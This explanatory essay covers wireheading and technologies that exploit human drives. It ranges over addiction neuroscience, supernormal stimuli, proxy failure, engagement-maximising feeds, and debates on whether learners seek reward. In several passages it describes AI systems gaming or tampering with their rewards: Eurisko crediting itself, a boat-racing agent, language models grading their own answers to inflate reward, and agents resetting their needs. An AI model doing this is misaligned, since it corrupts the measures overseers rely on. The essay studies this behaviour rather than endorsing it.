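# Wireheading and technologies that target human drives: how far can human values be hijacked?

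## What wireheading is and what would count as hijacking a value

Wireheading means stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly, instead of through the things in the world that the mechanism exists to reward. The agent may be an animal, a person or a computer program. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, explains it with a counter in the agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is. Normally the counter goes up when the agent reaches a goal, but in wireheading something reaches inside the head and turns it up directly. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* applies the word to any faking of reward signals, with drugs as well as electricity.

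Few people will ever have an electrode in their reward circuits, but many more use products that draw part of their appeal from much older motives, such as hunger, the urge to care for infants and the wish to be liked. These products might only take up people's time, or they might change what people care about. We need some terms to distinguish these two effects.

### The history of the word

In the early 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into their own brains. An essay in The Conversation traces the idea of artificial bliss further back, to the 1930s, when the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined skullcaps that stimulated the brain's centres directly. The idea spread quickly after the rat experiments, and by 1963 Isaac Asimov was worrying in print about an "addiction to end all addictions".

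The word "wirehead" came from another science fiction writer, Larry Niven. His story "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection the same year, according to the "Organlegging" entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Niven's wireheads have an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die of self-neglect.

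Writers on artificial intelligence then borrowed the term. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for programs that corrupt or exploit their own goal systems. The paper's earliest example is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored each one by its worth. One rule reached almost the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any conjecture that had already scored well.

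Writers still use "wireheading" loosely. In 2016 researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for collecting items along the course, but the boat kept circling through the same items and never finished the race. The Conversation's essay calls that wireheading. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call it specification gaming, because the boat exploited a badly designed reward without changing its own workings. They reserve "wireheading" for an agent that corrupts its internal parts, such as a cleaning robot that finds the memory address that stores its reward and overwrites the number. The same robot could also tamper with what it observes, or with its beliefs about how clean the room is.

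Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use nearly the same definition: an agent wireheads when it manipulates the measurement. They had small language models grade their own answers and used the grade as the training reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, the same model's accuracy reached about 0.20.

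*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes "farming" from wireheading in simulated agents. The agents have needs that build up over time and are rewarded for relieving them. An agent is farming if, for example, it drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up relieves a need. It is wireheading if it presses a button that resets its needs to zero. On one task, agents with the button succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

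AISafety.info also records another use of the term in AI safety, in which a powerful system told to make people happy might wirehead *them*, for instance by keeping everyone on heroin.

### Direct wireheading and indirect targeting

Metoyer's distinction also applies fairly well to people. *Direct wireheading* produces the reward signal by acting on the brain, usually with an electrode. *Indirect targeting* triggers a drive through the senses, using something people have made or selected for that purpose. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen showed that sensory signals alone can lead animals astray. Birds preferred bigger, spottier fake eggs to real ones, and neglected their own offspring for them. He called such exaggerated signals "supernormal stimuli".

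Drugs fall in between. Cocaine bypasses the senses, as an electrode does, but it spreads through the whole brain rather than acting at one chosen point.

Indirect targeting is harder to judge than direct wireheading because it usually includes something real. The current in an electrode doesn't represent anything in the world, whereas a phone message may come from an actual friend, and a dog is an actual animal that needs feeding. So even if we show that a product triggers an old drive, we still don't know how much of what the person gets is counterfeit.

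### From drive to endorsed value

Several different things motivate a parent who loves a small child, enjoys a phone and owns a dog. In everyday speech, we call all of them "what the parent wants".

The bottom layer consists of *drives*, inborn motivational tendencies such as the urge to care for infants and the wish to be liked. The *reward signal* is an internal signal of how well things just went, which leads a learning system to repeat or avoid what it did. When the child laughs, or a photo of the child collects approving comments, the parent becomes a little more likely to do the same again. Many such episodes produce *learned desires*, such as the parent's desire to check an app at nine in the evening. *Endorsed values* are the things a person cares about and, on reflection, wants to go on caring about. For the parent, these include the child's welfare but probably not the nine o'clock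 check.

The dog example shows why the layers need separate names. The dog's infant-like face may trigger the same drive as the child's face, yet the parent may come to value the dog for its own sake and endorse valuing it.

Berridge (2018) concludes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that hunger works mainly by making food, and signs of food, more attractive. The word "drive" could mislead here because psychologists from about 1900 to the 1970s pictured a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to get rid of it. Experiments undermined that picture. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could taste it. If Berridge is right, whoever controls the signs has a good deal of leverage over the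 drive, whether or not the underlying need is ever met.

### Wanting and liking

*Liking* is the pleasure of having a thing, and *wanting* is the pull towards it. They usually occur together, and until the late 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, assumed that the brain chemical dopamine accounted for both.

A way of measuring pleasure in rats changed Berridge's mind. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat eagerly, with no sign that they enjoyed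 the food more.

Wanting and liking also depend on different brain tissue. Berridge describes the circuitry of wanting as large and robust, while liking depends on a few small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, that respond to opioids and similar chemicals but never to dopamine. Berridge suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. It would also make wanting easier for a technology to target.

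In people, drugs that block dopamine lower ratings of how much someone wants more of a food or a drug, but not ratings of how pleasant it is. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and told the experimenters that both were placebo, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without pleasure or conscious desire. This laboratory result may not apply to habits such as checking a phone, but it shows that what people report can differ from what motivates them.

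Berridge also distinguishes this pull from deliberate wanting, which rests on a goal and a belief about how to reach it. The parent deliberately wants to be asleep by eleven, but when the phone buzzes, its pull is stronger for a minute or so.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats the separation of wanting from liking as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with dopamine. The clearest human cases fit this view. By Berridge's figures, 15% or more of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsive gambling, shopping or similar habits, which typically fade when the medication is reduced. But Berridge also cites brain scans of people with gambling, shopping or internet addictions, whose reward systems over-react to cues for their own addiction without any drug.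 These people were already addicted when they were scanned, so the scans can't show that the product caused the over-reaction. If the review is right, wanting should exceed liking with electrodes and drugs, and much less so with feeds or dogs.

### Four degrees of hijacking

Comparing an electrode with a news feed or a spaniel requires a common scale. The scale below was devised for this comparison and is not an established clinical or psychological measure.

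| What the technology captures | In the parent's case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The phone takes an hour a night that used to go to sleep | Use rises beyond what the person intended, and other activities shrink |
| Wanting | The parent grabs the phone at every buzz and expects little from it | Urges and effort grow while enjoyment stays flat or falls |
| Goals | The parent picks family outings for how they will look online | The person reorganises plans, money or friendships around the technology, even with no cue in sight |
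| Endorsed values | On calm reflection, the parent holds that the audience matters more than the child | The person's considered priorities change, and stay changed after a long time away |

Time is weak evidence by itself. A newborn also takes an hour of sleep a night, and usually a lot more.

These degrees of hijacking can occur separately. Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as intense urges that persist despite dire consequences, often alongside a sincere desire to quit. Such a person may arrange whole days around getting the drug, so that both their wanting and their goals have been hijacked, yet still endorse the same values as before. Severe addiction therefore does not by itself show that a person's values have changed.

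Endorsed values are the hardest to observe. Asking people about them is unreliable because, according to evidence Berridge reviews, people often construct explanations of their motives rather than observe them directly. Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence. If a parent pays for software that locks the phone at night, that is evidence about their values, and hours of scrolling do not contradict it.

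### When a change of values is growth

Values change all the time, usually without anyone objecting. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) takes up an older account by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which people acquire or abandon values, or an existing value becomes more or less widely held in a society. Any of these changes could be hijacking or growth.

The usual starting point is a distinction that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug, while a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish not to crave the drug. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, and a second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will. *Frankfurt's Theory* summarizes his view as holding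 that people have free will to the extent that their second-order volitions help determine which desire they act on.

Frankfurt describes three addicts who differ in how they regard their craving. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving had not moved him to, the willing addict is content to be moved by it, and the "wanton" addict has no view either way. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (*Mind*, 2017) defends Frankfurt's verdict that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling one is not. Neither has control over taking it, but only the willing addict's actions express who he is.

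On the four-degree scale, the unwilling addict has kept their endorsed values. The willing addict is harder to place, since they may have weighed up the drug and chosen it, or the drug may have caused their approval. Frankfurt's levels can't distinguish these cases because they describe how a person's desires fit together now, not how they came to fit together.

So how a value changed has to count. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. One natural criterion is whether the person steered the process and could have slowed or stopped it. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear and spends a month listening to it easily meets this criterion, while someone who learns to love jazz through a cult's drugs and pressure does not. Someone whose recommendation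 feed keeps playing jazz until they like it is a borderline case.

A second test is whether the person would still accept the change after learning exactly what caused it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a version for machines, in which a well-designed AI can accept a future self with different goals if the goals changed for valid reasons, but not if they changed through an "extraneous cause". Yudkowsky lists wireheading as one such cause.

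The parent can apply this test to their own values. If they learn that their tenderness towards the child owes a lot to hormones and the shape of a baby's face, they will most likely love the child as before. If they learn that the dog's face triggers the same drive, they may well be amused and keep the dog. But if they learn that they began to care about follower counts because a company tuned its feed to keep them scrolling, they may want to stop caring. A physical cause doesn't by itself make a change in values a hijacking. A person who starts to care about their friends again after taking an antidepressant knows that the drug changed them and is glad it did.

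The test can fail if a technology has completely captured the values someone endorses, because they will judge the full causal story by their new values and approve of it. Small steps make this problem worse. In a thought experiment that circulates among AI safety writers, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. After taking it, he is slightly more willing to take the next one.

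Asking the earlier self avoids that problem but creates another. Before the child was born, the parent might have decided against having one because of the lost sleep and hobbies, and would now consider that decision a mistake. A judgment about whether a value was hijacked is most reliable when the person before the change and the same person after a long time away from the technology agree. If they disagree, the disagreement alone can't show whether the person was hijacked or matured.

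## Theories of how a drive can be exploited

Animals can't measure calories or test whether a chick is their own, so they evolved to respond to signs they can detect, such as sweetness or a gaping beak. In their ancestors' environment, these signs accompanied the real benefit often enough for natural selection to favor the response. The response misfires when someone supplies the sign without the benefit, or a stronger sign than any ancestor encountered.

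### Supernormal stimuli

Besides the fake eggs, Tinbergen's best-known example comes from herring gulls, which he studied in the late 1940s. Gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill. He tested chicks with cardboard gull heads whose patches varied in colour and position, and the experiment became famous for showing that chicks prefer red.

In Tinbergen's original data, however, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited*. Tinbergen attributed this to having presented the red-patched head more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. Ten Cate also wrote an essay on how Tinbergen's accounts drifted further from the data with each retelling, until Tinbergen was describing an experiment he had never carried out. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten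 Cate's, reproduces the essay's abstract on a blog.

Ten Cate's group carried out both versions. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, the chicks again did not peck it most. When they showed all the heads equally often, the chicks pecked the red patch most. Tinbergen's hunch was therefore right, although his evidence was flawed. The chicks also lost interest in the red patch disproportionately when they saw it more often, so even a favourite sign can lose its effect with repetition. Comparing colours identifies the feature that triggers pecking, but it doesn't show that an exaggerated feature works better than the natural one.

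Cuckoos are better evidence for that. A common cuckoo chick that hatches in a reed warbler's nest gets rid of the other eggs and chicks, then has to get two small foster parents to feed a chick much larger than their own. Its calls stimulate them as much as a whole brood of warblers would, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025). Recordings of another parasite, the shiny cowbird, made great tits feed their chicks more often, although cowbirds don't use great tits as hosts.

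Tian and colleagues expected the same from barn swallows, which cuckoos use only occasionally. They placed a speaker near swallow nests in north-eastern China and played an hour of cuckoo calls, an hour of swallow calls or nothing. But male swallows fed their chicks less often during the cuckoo calls than during swallow calls or silence. Females also fed less when the calls came from cuckoos that warblers had raised. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, but that can't explain why the birds fed less than they did in silence. A stimulus is supernormal only for particular receivers, and the same call can make another species feed its chicks less.

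### How far the idea extends to people

In her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that supernormal stimuli affect people too, and her examples include junk food and television. *Superstimuli*, by brook, Multicore and Ruby on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a human superstimulus as a modern invention that satisfies a desire better than anything in the ancestral environment could, but harms survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. It quotes Yudkowsky's example of a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors could find.

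The candy bar is a strong case of a superstimulus because we can name the natural stimulus and measure how far the bar exceeds it. A news feed is a much weaker case because it isn't clear whether its natural counterpart is gossip, praise or news, or what the feed exaggerates. Without those answers, calling the feed a superstimulus adds little to the observation that people use it a lot. An infant-like face on a dog falls in between, since researchers can at least measure its proportions.

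The Forum's definition, unlike Tinbergen's, also includes harm to a person's high-level goals, and people usually disagree about whether a product causes such harm. People can also know that a sign is artificial, still feel its pull, and decide not to buy the candy bar, which gull chicks cannot do.

### Proxy failure

Tricked birds are one case of a more general problem. A plain-language account published by the University of Bonn (2023) describes a city that pays rat catchers for each rat's tail they hand in. Tails are a decent measure of dead rats until the city starts paying for them. Soon people see live rats without tails, presumably because the catchers have left them to breed, and some catchers start rat farms.

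In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this "proxy failure" and look for it in neuroscience, economics and ecology. A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal, as a rat's tail stands in for a dead rat. They claim that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes it a worse approximation of the goal. Some actions raise both the proxy and the goal, while others raise only the proxy. If the second kind is easier, whoever is rewarded for the proxy will find it and do more of it, and the proxy will rise more than the goal does.

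In a warbler's nest, begging is a proxy for hungry offspring, and a cuckoo chick exploits it by begging. In the brain, dopamine signals are a proxy for what is good for the organism. Such proxies often fail only partially. Sweetness, for example, is still a rough guide to calories, even in a supermarket. John and colleagues stress that pressure on a proxy need not make it useless, and much of their work concerns what limits the damage.

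The argument needs a goal for the proxy to drift away from. John and colleagues say the brain's goal is the organism's "fitness, utility, or wellbeing". The psychiatrist George Ainslie objects to this choice in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024). Natural selection shaped the reward mechanism but works far too slowly to set anyone's goals within a lifetime, so in practice reward has to set them. Birth control lowers the number of a person's offspring but can still raise their welfare, and we wouldn't normally say it had hijacked them.

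Even if reward sets our goals, Ainslie argues, an addiction differs from other rewarding activities in its time course. On this account, a proxy is a "hijacker" when the preference it produces is only temporary. One cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward climbs steeply as it gets close. In a common version of the formula, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay, measured here in days. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives three days before a reward of 20. Ten days before the smaller reward arrives, the two are worth 10/11 (0.9) and 20/14 (1.4), so a person prefers the larger. When the smaller reward is available at once, they are worth 10 and 5, so the person prefers the smaller. A drug or strong emotion can also cause a temporary preference by making a reward briefly more powerful than the person expected.

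Ainslie's criterion fits the addict who swears off drinking every morning, but it fits lasting changes in preference less well. If a technology permanently changed what someone endorsed, the new preference would be stable, and by this criterion the person would simply have a new goal.

Ainslie does describe how such a change might begin. Many of our goals are too abstract or distant to observe, so we adopt proxies for them, and a proxy that makes a good story can become a goal in its own right. An art collector, for example, may care that Matisse himself painted a picture. A proxy survives partly because of its "legibility", meaning how easy it is to read. A follower count is an extremely legible proxy for being liked.

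### Incentive sensitisation

Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory of addiction concerns how strongly a person wants a reward, rather than how the reward is measured. It holds that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-react to the drug and to cues associated with it, so the person wants the drug more without necessarily liking it more. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes the resulting compulsive wanting as lasting months or years.

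Normally, how strongly a cue makes someone want something depends on both the cue and the state of their body. Berridge discusses an experiment in which researchers flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Their reported mood didn't change, and the faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. Sensitisation changes the system that responds to the cue, so the same cue makes the person want the thing more.

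*Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews experiments in which animals gave themselves cocaine, which strengthened the excitatory connections onto their dopamine neurons for at least three months. Working for food strengthened the same connections for only seven days. So cocaine seems to amplify an ordinary learning process, but the difference in duration is a reason not to assume that a snack or a social media feed sensitises people as a drug does.

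### Redish's model of addiction

Dopamine also seems to carry a teaching signal. When an animal receives food it didn't expect, its dopamine neurons fire in a burst. With training, the burst moves to the cue that announces the food, and the food itself produces little or no response. If the food doesn't arrive, firing drops below its normal level. This is what we would expect if the neurons signaled a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

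In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug forced this signal upwards. Redish started from a standard learning rule:

error = γᵈ × (R + V(next)) − V(now)

new V(now) = old V(now) + learning rate × error

Here R is the reward, V is the learned value of a situation, and γᵈ shrinks rewards that arrive after a delay d. Once V(now) matches what follows, the error is zero and learning stops. For a drug, Redish added a dopamine surge, D, that learning cannot cancel:

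error = the larger of [γᵈ × (R + V(next)) − V(now) + D] and D

However high the expected value gets, the error never falls below D. Every dose therefore counts as better than expected.

Suppose a food and a drug each give an immediate reward of 1, with nothing of value afterwards, and that the learning rate is 0.1 and D is 0.5. The first helping of food produces an error of 1 and raises the food's value from 0 to 0.10. The first dose of the drug produces an error of 1.5 and raises the drug's value from 0 to 0.15. The table shows what happens next.

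| Times received | Value of food | Next error for food | Value of drug | Next error for drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.48 | 0.50 |

The food's value levels off at 1, which is what the food is worth. The drug's value is above 1 from the eleventh dose, and each further dose adds 0.05. Redish's own simulations used a much smaller D of 0.025, which slows the climb but doesn't stop it.

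The model accounts for several features of addiction without assuming any sensitisation. Early use is fairly ordinary because D has little effect at first. With experience, the simulated user will give up more for the drug than for natural rewards, but can still choose an alternative if it is large enough. Redish suggests this may be why paying people to stay off drugs partly works. V, the quantity that grows, is also closer to wanting than to liking, since it guides choices and needn't correspond to any pleasure.

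Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows forever, because the brain compensates for drugs in other ways. In a variant of the model where each dose cut the effect of dopamine by 1%, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was much the same.

### Testing the model

Redish's riskiest prediction was that drugs would not produce *blocking*. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light later added to the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. With a drug there should always be an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

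Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this prediction with cocaine, the drug on which Redish had built the model. They found that blocking did occur, which directly contradicts the prediction.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that nicotine would be a fairer test than cocaine, because cocaine keeps dopamine around for longer without making dopamine neurons fire in bursts. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then let them press a lever to turn on the second cue. With food, rats that had already learned a first cue made 59% of their presses on that lever, compared with 69% for the other rats, so blocking occurred. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%.

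Jaffe and colleagues conclude that nicotine resists blocking, but their evidence is weak. The difference between the food and nicotine patterns wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group clearly learned about the second cue, and the experiment can't test for blocking unless the control rats learned about it. Their argument about cocaine is also weak, since Keiflin and Janak cite recordings from awake rats in which cocaine did increase burst firing.

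The cocaine result is puzzling because Redish's starting assumption looks sound. Cocaine keeps producing dopamine surges even when a trained animal fully expects it, and an artificial surge can overcome blocking. In an experiment described by Keiflin and Janak, researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected sugar reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue that would normally have been blocked. The same stimulation between trials had no such effect. Timing may explain why cocaine differs from the light, because cocaine's surges are delayed and spread out, whereas the light arrived exactly with the reward. Stimulation by electrode or laser may therefore fit Redish's equation better than cocaine does.

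Later modellers kept parts of the idea. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a threshold for reward that rises after long drug use. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* divides decisions into levels, from abstract plans down to habits, and can account for blocking. It also offers an explanation for why punishment deters drug-seeking in animals early on but not after prolonged use. Earlier models implied that punishment should never work. In this one, early punishment lowers the value of the abstract plan to take the drug, so the animal stops before a strong low-level preference can form. After long use that preference is harder to dislodge, which matches Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

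Redish's model also has trouble with addictions that involve no drug. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, notes that the model seems to give drugs a unique power to create addiction, because a slot machine has no chemical way of forcing dopamine up. A feed doesn't either. If half the posts in a feed give a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, the learned value settles around 0.5, where the negative errors from dull posts offset the positive errors from good ones. Redish notes that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to a surprising one. If dull posts counted half as much as good ones, the value would settle at about 0.67, a third too high. That would be enough to make someone waste some time on the feed, but the value would not keep growing.

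### How exploiters find the right sign

Exploiting a drive requires a way to find a sign that works. Natural selection shaped the cuckoo's call, because chicks whose calls brought more food were more likely to survive and breed. This process requires no understanding of warblers, but it takes generations and produces a call suited to the usual host, which may be why the call failed on the swallows. Hosts also evolve defences. Barn swallows, for example, attack cuckoos and reject foreign eggs.

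Some cuckoos can adapt to a new host within a single generation. Horsfield's bronze cuckoo is normally raised by fairy-wrens and begs like a fairy-wren chick. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, when researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to thornbill nests, the chicks changed their calls before leaving the nest until the calls closely resembled those of young thornbills.

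A snack company, like evolution, works by trial and error, changing a recipe and watching what sells. It works much faster than evolution, so its customers' inborn tastes hardly change in the meantime. Evolution can correct a taste that is being exploited, but the correction takes generations to spread. Ainslie mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, which is probably one such correction.

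Algorithms that learn from clicks further speed up the search for products that exploit a drive. A platform can show different versions of a feed to different users and keep the one on which they stay longest. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point to two differences between online content and food. New kinds of content appear daily, while new foods reach the market fairly slowly. And a restaurant knows the nutritional content of what it serves, while a platform usually can't observe how much its content benefits users, so it has to rely on proxies such as viewing time.

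Unlike a warbler, a customer can leave for good, and this limits what a platform can get away with.

### When a platform learns from behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that tries to make its users happy but mistakes what they do for what they want. They compare it to a considerate host who sees a party guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

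In the model, each user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

Four quantities matter. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Finally, p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. A visit then has two phases, one in which system 2 gets something out of it and one in which only impulse keeps the user there:

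expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, a user guided only by System 2 would consume ten items on average and gain 0.5 from each. Suppose the platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
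| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none: the user stays away | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, so the steady rise in viewing looks like success until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the content that maximises viewing always leaves the user with zero benefit.

The platform can't solve this problem by studying viewing time more closely. It could have reached the same 14 items per visit without any moreishness, by holding system 2's interest for longer, and the user's benefit would then have been 7 instead of 1.

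Moreishness isn't always bad, either, because content that hooks system 1 may also be better content. If v rises by 0.4 times p in the example above, the user does best at a moreishness of 0.5, with a benefit of 6 from about 11 items. A platform that maximises viewing will get the user to view nearly 19 items, where the benefit is again zero. Only audits of real feeds can establish which kind of content a platform serves.

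The zero depends on the generous assumption that system 2 correctly predicts how a visit will go. Someone who always expects to look for five minutes but stays longer could keep visiting at a loss. The model also leaves out two effects that matter for hijacking. Past use doesn't change the user, so there is no tolerance, withdrawal or sensitisation, and system 2's preferences are fixed from the start. The model can therefore explain how a platform takes more of people's time than they would choose to give, but not how a platform could change what they would choose.

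## Theories of why a learning creature need not seek its own reward signal

Most people who read about brain electrodes or cocaine never seek out either. This needs explaining because animals learn from reward what to pursue, so a clever enough animal would seemingly come to pursue the reward itself, and would want an electrode in its brain as soon as it understood what electrodes do. Some explanations concern how a planner values things it hasn't tried. Others concern the body, which makes many rewards shrink as we get more of them.

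### The untried electrode

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, describes such a planner in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). It has a model of the world and a learned value for each thing in the model, and it picks the plan with the highest learned value. It can't find out from the reward system how rewarding an experience would be without having the experience. A much simpler process then uses the prediction error to correct the learned value. Byrnes pictures this process as a little demon that edits the planner's desires without understanding what they mean.

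Suppose a person can either walk with a friend or press a button that sends current into their reward circuits. A walk produces a reward of 5, and after many walks the person values it at 5. The current would produce a reward of 60, but the person has never pressed the button, so the learned value of pressing it is 0. The table uses the ordinary learning rule that Redish started from, with the same learning rate of 0.1.

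| Option | Actual reward | Learned value before any press | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Button | 60 | 0 | 6 | 11.4 |

Before the first press, the person chooses the walk, even if they know that the current would produce twelve times the reward. After one press, they choose the button. With a weaker current that gives a reward of 20, it would take three presses before they preferred the button. They would still prefer the walk after the first two, so something else, such as curiosity or a friend's encouragement, would have to prompt the third.

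Byrnes uses the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent when he imagines taking it. Reading neuroscience papers barely changes the learned value of a drug, while taking the drug changes it a lot. This explains why people become addicted to cocaine after using it and not after reading about it. Giving an untried drug a starting value of zero is an idealisation, because someone who has enjoyed other drugs can guess by analogy, and advertisers work hard to give untried products a value.

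The protection ends with the first press, and a person's existing values can lead them to it. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he wanted to take it out for its own sake, and would do so with no idea why. An electrode requires brain surgery, so nobody tries one on a whim. A first look at a feed takes little effort, and people usually have a decent reason for it, such as seeing a friend's wedding photos. So this argument is much more reassuring about electrodes than about phones.

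### Is reward what a learner pursues?

In 2022 Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made the general claim that reward is not the "optimization target" of the systems we train with it. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. When someone eats pizza with friends and enjoys the taste, the enjoyment strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, perhaps about their friends or the way to the pizza shop. They don't come to care more about reward unless they were thinking about it.

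Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may eventually work out what the button does, but its training has strengthened plans for dealing with rubbish, and seizing the button wouldn't further those plans. It would even hinder them, because a robot that kept rewarding itself for pressing the button would soon stop collecting rubbish. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason. They have learned to care about things like their dogs, and they can see that they would stop caring if they wireheaded.

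Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it did not produce people who try to maximise that spread. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, a system that pursues red objects will score as well as one that pursues reward.

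Turner accepts that some people care about reward, and thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. Turner's claim that a learner need not seek reward covers only training methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning ahead over predicted rewards. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely in language models, because these models have already read about reward before their reward training begins.

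The essayist Gwern objects that even the methods Turner has in mind can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a simple network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to choose left. If someone moves the reward to the right lever after training, the network keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect. But a network that also receives a record of its past rewards may choose the wrong lever about five times and then switch, with no further training. It has learned to choose whichever lever gives the reward, and presumably it would choose a lever that faked the record just as readily.

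A different objection is that wireheading can be likely even if a trained system needn't care about reward. A creature's reward system is part of the world it acts on, so it can tamper with that system, and successful tampering produces more reward than anything else it could do. A powerful enough learning process will therefore find a way to tamper, whatever the creature cared about to begin with. On this view, the human learning process is fairly weak, and the rest of the brain can keep dangerous rewards out of its reach. People become addicted when they fail to foresee what a few doses will do to them.

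This objection and Turner's argument agree about what happens before and after the first press, but disagree about how often the first press will happen. For people, that depends largely on access and foresight, so we will learn more from counting who tries what than from further theory.

A cognitive neuroscientist in the debate takes a third position, that people do pursue reward, but badly. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user a perfectly pleasant but illusory life. The neuroscientist suggests that people say they would refuse it because the thought of their family's grief is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would gain. If so, people who reason more carefully should be more willing to use the machine, which Turner's argument gives no reason to expect.

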